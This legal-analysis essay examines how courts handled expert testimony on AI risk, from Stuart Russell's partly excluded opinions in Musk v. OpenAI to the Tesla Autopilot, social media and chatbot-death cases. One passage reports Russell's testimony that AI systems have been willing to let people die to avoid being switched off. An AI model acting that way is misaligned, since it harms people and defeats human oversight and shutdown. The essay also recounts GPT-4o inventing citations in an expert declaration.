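The judge first considered Russell's qualifications and readily accepted them. He had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. OpenAI had not disputed his credentials. According to Local News Matters, its lawyers argued at the hearing that his opinions had too little scientific support and were just his personal views.

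OpenAI also argued that the opinions were irrelevant because Russell had formed no view of the company's safety practices. The judge disagreed and admitted the first two opinions. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, and she found that the power and risks of AI were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case". She also saw no unfair prejudice, since Musk had started his own for-profit AI company. Presumably she thought that if Russell alarmed the jurors about companies racing to build AGI, some of that alarm would be directed at Musk.

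OpenAI separately argued that the third opinion rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article, which is the *ipse dixit* objection from *Joiner*. The judge responded by pointing to Russell's experience, including his work on AI safety policy and his role in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She cited *Fortune Dynamic v. Victoria's Secret* (2010), a trademark case in which the Ninth Circuit accepted forty years in an industry as a sufficient basis for an expert's testimony. She also noted that Russell had cited massive private investment in AI as evidence of the incentives.

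This is the most generous of the judge's rulings. Russell is a computer scientist, and an economist would be better placed to say what drives companies and governments. The judge also wrote little about how his experience led to his conclusion. The evidence of investment probably matters more than his fifty years of experience. Still, Russell's opinion is modest, and OpenAI could challenge it on cross-examination by asking whether the same incentives applied to Musk.

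### Why she excluded the fourth

OpenAI called the fourth opinion "speculative and unreliable". Gonzalez Rogers excluded it without adopting that description, on narrower grounds than press coverage of the trial might suggest.

Russell's report cited other people's estimates of the probability that AGI will cause human extinction, and OpenAI complained that he had not analysed them himself. At the hearing, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion, which seriously weakened the case for admitting the estimates. If a technology executive tells an interviewer that the chance of extinction is 20 percent, and Russell repeats the figure in court as evidence that the chance is about 20 percent, the figure is hearsay. OpenAI's lawyers cannot ask the absent executive how he arrived at it, and they cannot usefully ask Russell because the estimate isn't his.

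The judge quoted the Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Shih* (2023), under which an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". *Shih* was a criminal case about exporting semiconductors to China, and "testimonial" is a criminal-law term for statements made with a prosecution in mind, which a defendant has a constitutional right to challenge face to face. An executive's guess about extinction is not testimonial, but the concern about experts who merely repeat others applies in civil cases too. The judge reasoned similarly elsewhere in the order. Musk's lawyers could not use a former OpenAI board member's testimony to introduce quotations from a newspaper article she had not written, though they could use testimony about an article that two former board members had written themselves.

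The judge also relied on Rule 403, finding that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the fourth opinion's value as proof "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it encourages jurors to decide a case for the wrong reason. OpenAI's lawyer had argued at the hearing that talk of extinction might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Frightened jurors might well want to punish OpenAI even if it had not broken a promise to Elon Musk.

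Both grounds concern the probabilities, but the fourth opinion, as Russell worded it, contains no probability. The judge could have struck out the borrowed figures and let him testify, without giving figures, that neglected risks might become catastrophic. Instead, she excluded the whole opinion and did not explain why she excluded the rest.

The judge did not object to rough numbers in general. In the same order she admitted Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed between 50 and 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. The judge replied that the facts were novel and that Wazzan had explained each of his four inputs, which included Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017. She said any cherry-picking affected the weight of his testimony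 rather than its admissibility. Wazzan's range is wide, and another expert could easily have produced a different one. But the estimate was his own, so OpenAI could ask him to defend every step, whereas nobody in the courtroom could have defended the extinction figures that way.

### When an expert may rely on other people's work

Rule 703 lets experts rely on other people's findings, but they must still reach their own conclusions. For example, a cardiologist recommending surgery can rely on a radiologist's reading of a scan, as cardiologists ordinarily do. But if she only repeats the radiologist's report, she is a conduit for it, and the other side should get to question the radiologist.

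Rule 703 also limits what the jury can hear about inadmissible material an expert relies on. The side that calls her can disclose the material only if its value in helping jurors evaluate her opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This is the reverse of the test in Rule 403, which favours admitting evidence. An expert might therefore properly take a frightening figure into account but not be allowed to tell the jury about it.

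Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Rule 703 in her ruling, though Musk's lawyers could have made a reasonable argument from it. They had told her that they cited the industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed, not to quantify it. Experts in a field with little data often consider what well-informed colleagues believe. But it is unclear whether any expert reasonably relies on a colleague's figure without knowing where it came from.

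A published survey would have put Russell in a stronger position. Suppose he had cited a survey of 1,000 AI researchers whose median answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction, and had studied how the organisers chose the sample and worded the question, and how many people did not reply. OpenAI could not have called the figure unsourced, and it could have cross-examined him on each of those points. Courts are used to surveys. In the *Victoria's Secret* case that the judge cited, the Ninth Circuit also held that a trial judge had been wrong to exclude a consumer survey over its technical flaws, and the Federal Circuit took a similar view of the survey in *Barry v. DePuy*. A separate exception to the hearsay rule lets an expert read out passages from a learned publication that she relied on, if she or someone else shows that it is a reliable authority.

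However, shoppers' answers in a trademark survey are direct evidence of whether they confuse two brands, while the AI researchers' answers are direct evidence only of what researchers believe. To use those answers as evidence of the actual chance of extinction, Russell would have to show that researchers are good at estimating it, and nobody knows whether they are. The survey would support the claim that many AI researchers take this risk seriously much better than the claim that the risk is 5 percent.

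Russell might also have used a structured forecast, in which a panel of forecasters give estimates, explain their reasons to one another and revise, and an organiser combines the results by a fixed rule. If he had run such a panel, or had examined its reasoning and adopted the result, he would have been offering his own opinion and the conduit objection would have failed. OpenAI would then have needed a ruling on whether anyone can reliably forecast an unprecedented event, a question the judge avoided.

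A survey or forecast would probably not have changed the outcome of this trial. Jurors deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust did not need to know whether the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 20 percent, so even a well-supported figure would have had little value as evidence and could easily have frightened them. If a plaintiff claimed instead that a developer had taken too few precautions against a catastrophe, the size of the risk would be close to the centre of the case, and a judge would have to take a survey or forecast much more seriously.

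### What Russell said under oath about percentages

Russell testified under oath before the trial, in a deposition on December 2, 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes it at length. Asked whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk", he called that the right question and did not offer a percentage. He attributed an estimate of 25 percent to the economist Daron Acemoglu and said, "I don't know where he gets that from," except that it was Acemoglu's best guess based on all he understood about the technology, the safety research and the likelihood of regulation. Russell said that leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies gave figures in the same range.

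When the question came up again, Russell answered that it was "very difficult partly because we don't understand how these systems work". He said the evidence so far was qualitative and gave the example of systems that were willing to let people die to avoid being switched off. PC Gamer suggests he was partly referring to experiments by Anthropic, a rival AI company.

These answers were honest, and they were very useful to OpenAI because a witness who says he doesn't know where a number comes from cannot help a jury decide whether to believe it.

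Russell's argument did not need a precise estimate of the risk. He proposed that humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and he said that nothing in the experts' estimates suggested AI was anywhere near that safe. With about 8 billion people alive, that limit equals an average of 80 deaths a year, while a risk of 1 percent a year equals an average of 80 million. If the 1 percent overstated the real risk a thousandfold, the real risk would still be a thousand times his limit. Anyone who accepts the limit can therefore be extremely unsure of the true risk and still conclude that it is too high.

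This is a good argument for a regulator, who can require a company to show that its product is safe enough before releasing it. It works less well for a plaintiff, who has to prove that the danger exists. The 1 in 100 million figure is a judgment about what risk people ought to tolerate, on which a computer scientist has no special authority.

### Did Russell estimate 1 to 3 percent a year?

A Local News Matters report on the March 13 hearing appears to contradict the order. According to the report, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had determined, with no scientific basis, that there was a 1 to 3 percent risk of an existential event each year for ten years. Twelve days later, the judge wrote in the order that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, as Musk's side had confirmed. The order is better evidence of Russell's position because the report is a journalist's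 summary of what an opposing lawyer said about him.

A little arithmetic may explain the discrepancy. If the risk in each year is *p*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − *p*)^10, assuming that the risk stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The chance that the disaster happens at some point in the decade is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. For *p* = 0.01 this is 1 − 0.904, or about 10 percent. For *p* = 0.03 it is 1 − 0.737, or about 26 percent. (Multiplying 3 percent by ten would give 30 percent, which is too high because it counts more than one extinction.)

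The upper figure is close to the 25 percent that Russell mentioned in his deposition, so the lawyer may have been attributing the industry leaders' estimates, spread over ten years, to Russell. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two accounts.

The yearly figure of 3 percent and the ten-year figure of 26 percent describe the same risk, but the ten-year figure sounds far more alarming, so a jury that hears either number needs to know the period it covers. Russell's tolerable level, compounded the same way, comes to about 1 in 10 million over a decade. Even the lower end of the range the lawyer gave is about a million times higher.

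### The "doomer" motion

OpenAI criticized Russell's public views as well as his methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes the company's motion, which called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had made a career of public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity. The lawyers also called his views "dystopian" and "alarmist".

The Midas Project, a civil society group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of inconsistency. In 2023 Altman and Russell had both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that a race at the expense of safety had nothing to do with the case, although the company's charter warns of such a race in the late stages of developing AGI. The Midas Project was not neutral, since it had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and OpenAI had subpoenaed its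 communications with journalists and lawmakers in the Musk case. But the documents it cited are public.

The charge is a fair criticism of the word "doomer" but a weaker reason to admit the fourth opinion. A company can, without contradiction, believe that a risk deserves attention and argue that a particular witness has no sound basis for testifying about its size. The 2023 statement contained no probability. OpenAI's past warnings might have been evidence in their own right, but Russell could not use them in place of a method.

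### The argument over the slide

On April 30, before the jury came in, the lawyers resumed the argument while Russell waited to testify. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, had prepared a slide mentioning the risk of a catastrophic event. OpenAI objected, and Molo replied that the judge had barred only numerical estimates of extinction and left him free to mention the risk.

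The judge's written reasons gave him some support because they dealt only with the numbers, but her ruling had excluded an opinion that contained no number. She settled the matter by forbidding Russell to discuss catastrophe or extinction in any form. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) has the fullest account of what followed. Molo protested that she was keeping "scientifically accepted" risks from the jury and told her, "We all could die because of AI." She answered that plenty of people would not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands either, but that it did not matter because the court was not going to get into those issues.

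"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, a remark that Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) also quotes. She added that such a trial might one day take place in federal court.

In March she had objected to borrowed and unsupported probabilities. By April she mainly wanted to keep the trial on its subject, and better evidence from Russell would not have met that concern. She did not find in the order that catastrophe lacked credibility, though NTD also quotes her as saying that he could testify "to the risks I've found credible", which might suggest that she had judged it so.

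The two positions are compatible. A judge can think that AI's general risks help jurors understand why OpenAI's founders cared about its mission, and that human extinction adds little except fear. But Musk, who as a fact witness could describe his own motives, had already told the jury that AI "could also kill everyone" while explaining why he wanted to create OpenAI. The result was odd because jurors heard the most extreme claim about AI from a party to the lawsuit and could not hear from Russell whether it was plausible.

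### What the jury heard

Russell testified on May 4. Local News Matters reported that he outlined risks on a "societal scale", including very high unemployment, the rapid spread of disinformation, and tools that magnify what people with evil intent can do. SecurityWeek reported that he also cited racial and gender discrimination, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. Nearly all of these harms already exist or could occur without superhuman AI.

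Russell spent much of his time on the third opinion. He said that the first company to develop AGI would gain a very big advantage, and that a handful of AGI companies might come to control most of the world's economic activity. With that much at stake, he said, safety could become "a secondary consideration". He called making AI systems safe "an unsolved scientific problem", which was probably as close as he could get to the excluded opinion without breaking the judge's ruling.

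The cross-examination showed why the judge had not thought the admitted opinions unfair to OpenAI. A lawyer told Russell that Tesla, one of Musk's companies, was trying to develop AGI, and asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he did not know whether Tesla was, but that if so, "then, yes".

Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek. A fee does not make an expert's testimony inadmissible, but jurors may consider it when deciding how much to believe. Russell had been warning about advanced AI for years before the lawsuit, so it would be hard to argue that the money bought his opinion.

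### What the ruling settles

None of this testimony affected the result, because Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments. The three-year deadline Musk missed depended on what he knew and when, and Russell had no evidence to offer on that. The judge dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal would most likely be about the deadline, so a higher court may never review the ruling on Russell.

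A trial judge's ruling on evidence does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, but lawyers will still cite this one, and it can help plaintiffs considerably. A federal judge applying the stricter version of Rule 702 accepted a computer scientist as an expert on the risks of AI. She let him explain those risks even though he had not studied the defendant, and she accepted his experience, together with some evidence of investment, as enough basis for an opinion about the incentives of a whole industry.

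The judge excluded the fourth opinion on grounds of hearsay and prejudice, in a case that was not about catastrophic risk. OpenAI had asked her to find the opinion speculative and unreliable, but she did not rule on that basis. Defendants will cite the exclusion, and some will probably claim it means that catastrophic risk is too speculative for a courtroom, which she did not hold. She never had to decide whether an expert could give their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe and defend the reasoning behind it. Russell did not offer one, and he told OpenAI's lawyers that such an estimate would be very difficult.

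## Proving that an AI system or platform caused harm that has already happened

Stuart Russell's excluded opinion concerned a catastrophe that may never happen. Most people who sue over AI have already suffered an injury, which makes their experts' work easier. After a car crash, experts for both sides can examine the damaged car and usually a second-by-second log of what its software did, so they argue mostly about causation.

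### General and specific causation

General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the social media addiction lawsuits in California's state courts, explained in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) that a general causation expert has to show only that a product can cause the harm in some part of the population, even if other things can cause it too. A specific causation expert, she explained, has to know how much the plaintiff was exposed to the product and what else might have caused the harm.

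Statistics can show that a product causes harm in general without showing that it probably harmed a particular plaintiff. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 teenagers who don't use an app develop an eating disorder, compared with 15 in every 10,000 who do, and careful studies show that the app is responsible for the difference. This establishes general causation, but 10 of every 15 users who fall ill would have done so anyway. The chance that the app caused a particular user's illness is therefore 5/15, or 33 percent, and a plaintiff with no other evidence loses. If the rate among users were 25 in 10,000, the chance would be 15/25, or 60 percent, and she would win.

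In general, if a product multiplies the risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a given user's illness is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2. The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to the Bendectin plaintiffs in 1995. Evidence about the individual can greatly raise or lower this chance.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed but leaves the driver responsible. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly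 injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. The hard question was therefore whether he would have been paying attention if Tesla had designed Autopilot differently.

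Angulo and Benavides's family relied on two experts in driver-assistance design. Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, worked mainly from the car's log. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, assessed the design more broadly, including how well it kept drivers attentive. Tesla accepted their qualifications but asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude their testimony as speculative and unreliable.

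Bloom admitted three of Moore's five opinions. The first was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. According to the log, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, and he took an average of two and a half minutes to reset it. On the night of the crash, it had locked him out once, and he was one warning away from a second. Moore concluded that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have been driving without Autopilot or have behaved better to avoid losing it.

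Tesla replied that a longer penalty would have changed the whole earlier pattern of lockouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom found this persuasive but left it to the jury, since an expert does not have to be certain. She was more lenient about Moore's "empirical study" of other Tesla drivers, which consisted of undocumented conversations. She agreed that these were hardly an empirical study, but held that an engineer may draw on experience. The judges who excluded the doctor in *Engilis* might have been stricter, though the log would probably have been enough without the conversations.

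Moore's second opinion was that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one. He cited the owner's manual, which reserves automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, and at least two other manufacturers that already restricted their systems. His third opinion was that the car should have warned McGee or braked, because its data showed it had detected the obstacles.

Bloom excluded the other two opinions. Moore said Tesla had trained its customers poorly, but did not say what training they lacked or how it would have helped. He also said that letting McGee use "beta" software had exposed him to significant risk. Moore remarked that this opinion "speaks for itself", but he did not explain what Tesla meant by "beta" or why such software is more dangerous.

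Cummings also criticised Tesla's driver training, and Bloom admitted her opinion because she showed what it was based on. Tesla's own experts had confirmed that the company gave drivers no formal instruction, and in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That was only 7 percent, and Cummings conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people, but these points affected only the weight of her opinion, not its admissibility.

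The plaintiffs in turn tried to exclude Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, who had tested three other 2019 cars to show that none could have avoided the crash. Bloom asked whether his tests were "substantially similar" to the accident. She excluded the daytime tests, in which a car approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour, but admitted the night tests, in which a car approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 miles per hour.

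At the trial in July 2025, Cummings told jurors that drivers had trouble accessing the warnings in the manual, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). Moore testified that if the software had refused to run on that road, "this crash would not have happened", as The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025) reported. This was a stronger claim than he had made before trial, when he had accepted that McGee might have crashed even without Autopilot.

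The jury nearly had much less data to consider. Electrek (2025), a trade site citing the trial transcript, reported that the car sent crash data to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs learned this only because Moore recovered evidence from the Autopilot computer.

The jury found Tesla 33 percent to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). About $43 million of that was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The compensation is consistent with Tesla paying a third of about $129 million in losses. So the jurors evidently accepted the experts' view that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash, but put most of the blame on the driver.

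In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending. In a July brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies argued that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

Few such cases reach a jury. Fortune (2025) reported that many similar lawsuits against Tesla had ended in dismissal or settlement, and that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle this one for $60 million. Other plaintiffs have their expert's testimony excluded, as Engilis did. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2025) described a case about a Tesla battery fire in which the trial judge excluded an expert's opinion that the battery cell walls were too thin, and that claim then failed without a trial.

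### The social media addiction trials

General causation was the main scientific dispute in the lawsuits accusing Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of harming children's mental health with addictive designs, such as endless scrolling and algorithmic feeds. It was hardly an issue in *Benavides*, since everyone knows that a car can kill. Depression, however, has many causes, and a child who spends hours on Instagram is exposed both to Meta's design and to other people's posts. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for those posts.

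The companies asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' general causation experts, arguing that none could separate the effects of design from those of content. She replied that a plaintiff need only show that design was a substantial factor in the injury. She also noted that many of the studies had found links to poor mental health regardless of what the children were viewing, which she thought pointed to design. That inference is rather weak, because a study that does not measure content cannot rule it out as the cause. But her job was to decide whether the experts had a reasonable basis for their opinions, and she left the rest to the jury.

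Kuhl accepted the basis for Gary Goldfield's opinion. He had searched five years of research for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and then applied the Bradford Hill criteria. Epidemiologists use these nine considerations, such as how strong a link is, whether the exposure came first and whether more exposure brings more harm, to judge whether the link is causal. The companies objected that he had lumped all the platforms and harms together. In 2023 a federal judge had excluded experts on acetaminophen, a painkiller, partly because they combined autism and ADHD with other disorders. Kuhl distinguished that case because its plaintiffs claimed only those two conditions, while the plaintiffs before her claimed a wide range of mental and emotional harm.

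The judge excluded one of Goldfield's opinions, that the companies "knew or should have known" that children were especially vulnerable. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reported that she admitted ten of the eleven experts. Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reported that she barred the experts from discussing the companies' intentions.

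Kuhl relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a California appeals court ruled that experts could blame a man's lymphoma on diesel exhaust although no study had reached that conclusion. The court reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose because researchers haven't finished studying it. Experts must still address existing research. In a 2023 case about diabetes drugs, another California appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had relied on a single trial, admitted that its result might be due to chance, and disregarded other human studies that found no link.

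The first Los Angeles trial ended in March 2026 with a verdict against Meta and YouTube, a day after a jury verdict in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles plaintiff, a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, won $6 million. It is hard to know how much the scientists contributed to that result. The jurors did not find Meta's chief executive credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

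Before later trials, Kuhl turned to specific causation. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reported that she let the companies introduce evidence of other possible causes of a plaintiff's distress, including sexual assault. Such evidence is painful for plaintiffs, but a jury can hardly decide what caused someone's depression without it.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who ruled on Russell, also oversees the federal social media cases. In February 2026 she refused to exclude six experts on the disruption and costs to school districts (Eslinger, 2026, *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*). In March she excluded key opinions from the companies' own experts (Daily Journal, 2026, *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*). A trial of claims by state governments began in August, but before a jury could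 decide whether the states' experts were right, Meta ended it by agreeing to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports that the deal covers 47 states.

### The chatbot death cases

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court ruled on any expert testimony.

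The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The case still appears to be pending, with no reported ruling on experts.

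Chatbot cases combine the difficulties of the other two kinds. As in *Benavides*, there is a detailed log, which here records both sides of the conversation. But suicide, like depression, usually has several causes, and there is little research on how often chatbots contribute to it. *Garner* should help the Raines' experts on general causation, since under it California judges are not supposed to require a study that has already reached the expert's conclusion. On specific causation, a psychiatrist could compare Adam's state of mind before and during the months he used ChatGPT. OpenAI's psychiatrist would read the same messages and might conclude that he was already in danger.

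### An AI expert with invented sources

*Kohls v. Ellison* concerned a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock said he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting and that it had generated the false citations. He stood by his conclusions and offered a corrected version.

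In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept the correction. She wrote that including false citations in a statement made under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court". She faulted him for failing to check what the AI produced, not for using it in research.

The ruling is not evidence that research on AI misinformation is unreliable. Provinzino did not find Hancock unqualified or his conclusions wrong, and she declined to exclude a declaration on the same subject by Jevin West, another misinformation researcher. A court should also exclude testimony from an epidemiologist who invented two articles about asbestos, though doing so would not weaken the evidence that asbestos causes cancer. A judge who cannot assess the science herself has to rely partly on whether the expert has been careful, and citations are among the few things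 she can easily check.

### Which AI expertise courts have credited

Most of the experts whom judges admitted in the injury cases work in professions older than the products. Moore reconstructs accidents, and Goldfield used methods that epidemiologists have applied to drugs and chemicals for decades. They could support their opinions with a log, a manual, a competitor's design or published studies. Moore's "beta" opinion failed because he had no such evidence for it, though nobody doubted his expertise.

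Neither Judge Bloom nor Judge Kuhl required an expert to explain what happens inside the software when it makes a decision. Cummings said that questions about improving Autopilot's decision-making were for Tesla's engineers, and Bloom still admitted Cummings's opinion. Florida law allowed this because a plaintiff there can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing a better design.

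Many other states require proof that a safer design was feasible. In those states, a family suing over a chatbot may need an expert to show that training the model differently would have prevented the harmful replies without making it much less useful. The expert could test this directly by retraining the model and sending it the same messages, but only if the company gave her access.

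## The probability of a disaster that has not happened

The experts in the Tesla and social media cases were explaining injuries that had already occurred. When the disaster lies in the future, an expert can offer only a probability, which courts and agencies must use to make yes-or-no decisions. A court decides whether the danger is real enough for someone to sue over, a requirement called standing. A judge may then have to decide whether to issue an injunction, a court order to stop the activity before any harm occurs. An agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may have to show that a risk is large enough to regulate. The thresholds differ, so the same risk can be large enough for one purpose and too small for another.

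### When a future injury is enough to sue

Federal courts may decide only real disputes. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that is "actual or imminent", a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that winning the case would remedy the injury.

In the Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. Five justices held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on too many uncertain steps. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this particular law to do it, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations.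 A series of steps can be unlikely to all happen even if each step is likely. If five independent steps each have an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Justice Breyer (2013), writing for the four dissenters, replied that the harm was not "speculative" and was as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense.

The majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the justices unanimously treated the two phrases as alternatives, so a plaintiff can now satisfy either one. The Court has never specified what numerical probability counts as "substantial".

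### One in 200,000, half a million times

A federal appeals court once accepted a very small probability. In 2004 the EPA let some farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, after an international deadline for ending its use. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it thought the exemption was too generous. Its expert predicted more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

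In March 2006, Judges Randolph, Edwards and Henderson dismissed *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* because they considered the yearly risk to the group's members trivial. The EPA's own expert then told the court that a lifetime figure was more appropriate than a yearly one. That August, the judges changed their minds and found that the group had standing to sue.

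An expert for the pesticide industry put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the exemption at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly 500,000 members, so these rates imply about 2.5 and 3.9 cases, and the court inferred that two to four members would develop cancer. Although the risk to any one member was extremely small, even the industry's figure implies a chance of about 92 percent that at least one member would develop cancer (1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000).

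The choice of period mattered here, as it did with the extinction figures in the Musk case. A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000 is 1 in 16 million a year when spread over eighty years.

NRDC had standing to sue but lost, because the international decisions it relied on were not enforceable law in American courts. The judges also declined to say whether courts should use numbers at all when deciding standing, and the same court soon became more demanding. In a case about tyre-pressure warnings, the D.C. Circuit (2007) asked the consumer group Public Citizen for more evidence that a weak safety standard endangered its 130,000 members. The group had to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. The D.C. Circuit (2008) found its response inadequate and dismissed the case.

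### A 1 percent chance of a flood

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake fed by a melting glacier. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE in Germany. He wanted it to pay about €17,000, roughly half a percent of the cost of protecting the city from a flood. That percentage matched RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions.

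In *Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the appeals court in Hamm appointed its own experts, as German courts normally do, and the judges travelled with them to Peru. The experts estimated a chance of about 1 percent that floodwater would reach Lliuya's house within thirty years, and they expected any water that did to be too shallow and slow to threaten it. Lliuya's side objected that the experts had relied too much on past events and too little on the effects of warming, which can loosen rock above the lake. The court accepted the experts' estimate and rejected the claim because the danger to his property was not concrete enough. It also held that a large emitter could, in principle, have to pay for protection against a danger it had helped to create.

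A 1 percent risk over thirty years is 2,000 times the 1 in 200,000 risk that was enough for NRDC, although a flooded house is a lesser harm than cancer. The main difference is that NRDC needed only to get into court, while Lliuya had to prove a serious danger to win. NRDC could also point to the risk across half a million members, while Lliuya had one house. Because the court used neutral experts, the judges did not have to choose between experts hired by each side, but Lliuya had little chance once the neutral experts had settled on a low probability.

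### Stopping an activity before it does harm

A trial can take years, and a disaster might happen before it ends, so a plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the defendant in the meantime. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is "likely" without the injunction, not just possible. Human extinction would be irreparable, but a plaintiff who estimates its probability at 5 percent has not shown that it is likely.

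An older case is more favorable to such a plaintiff. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts a dispute from the 1940s between a Kentucky railway and a coal company that was removing the coal pillars that supported its mine. The railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its track. The trial judge refused to stop the mining because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeals court agreed that this was unlikely but reversed him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

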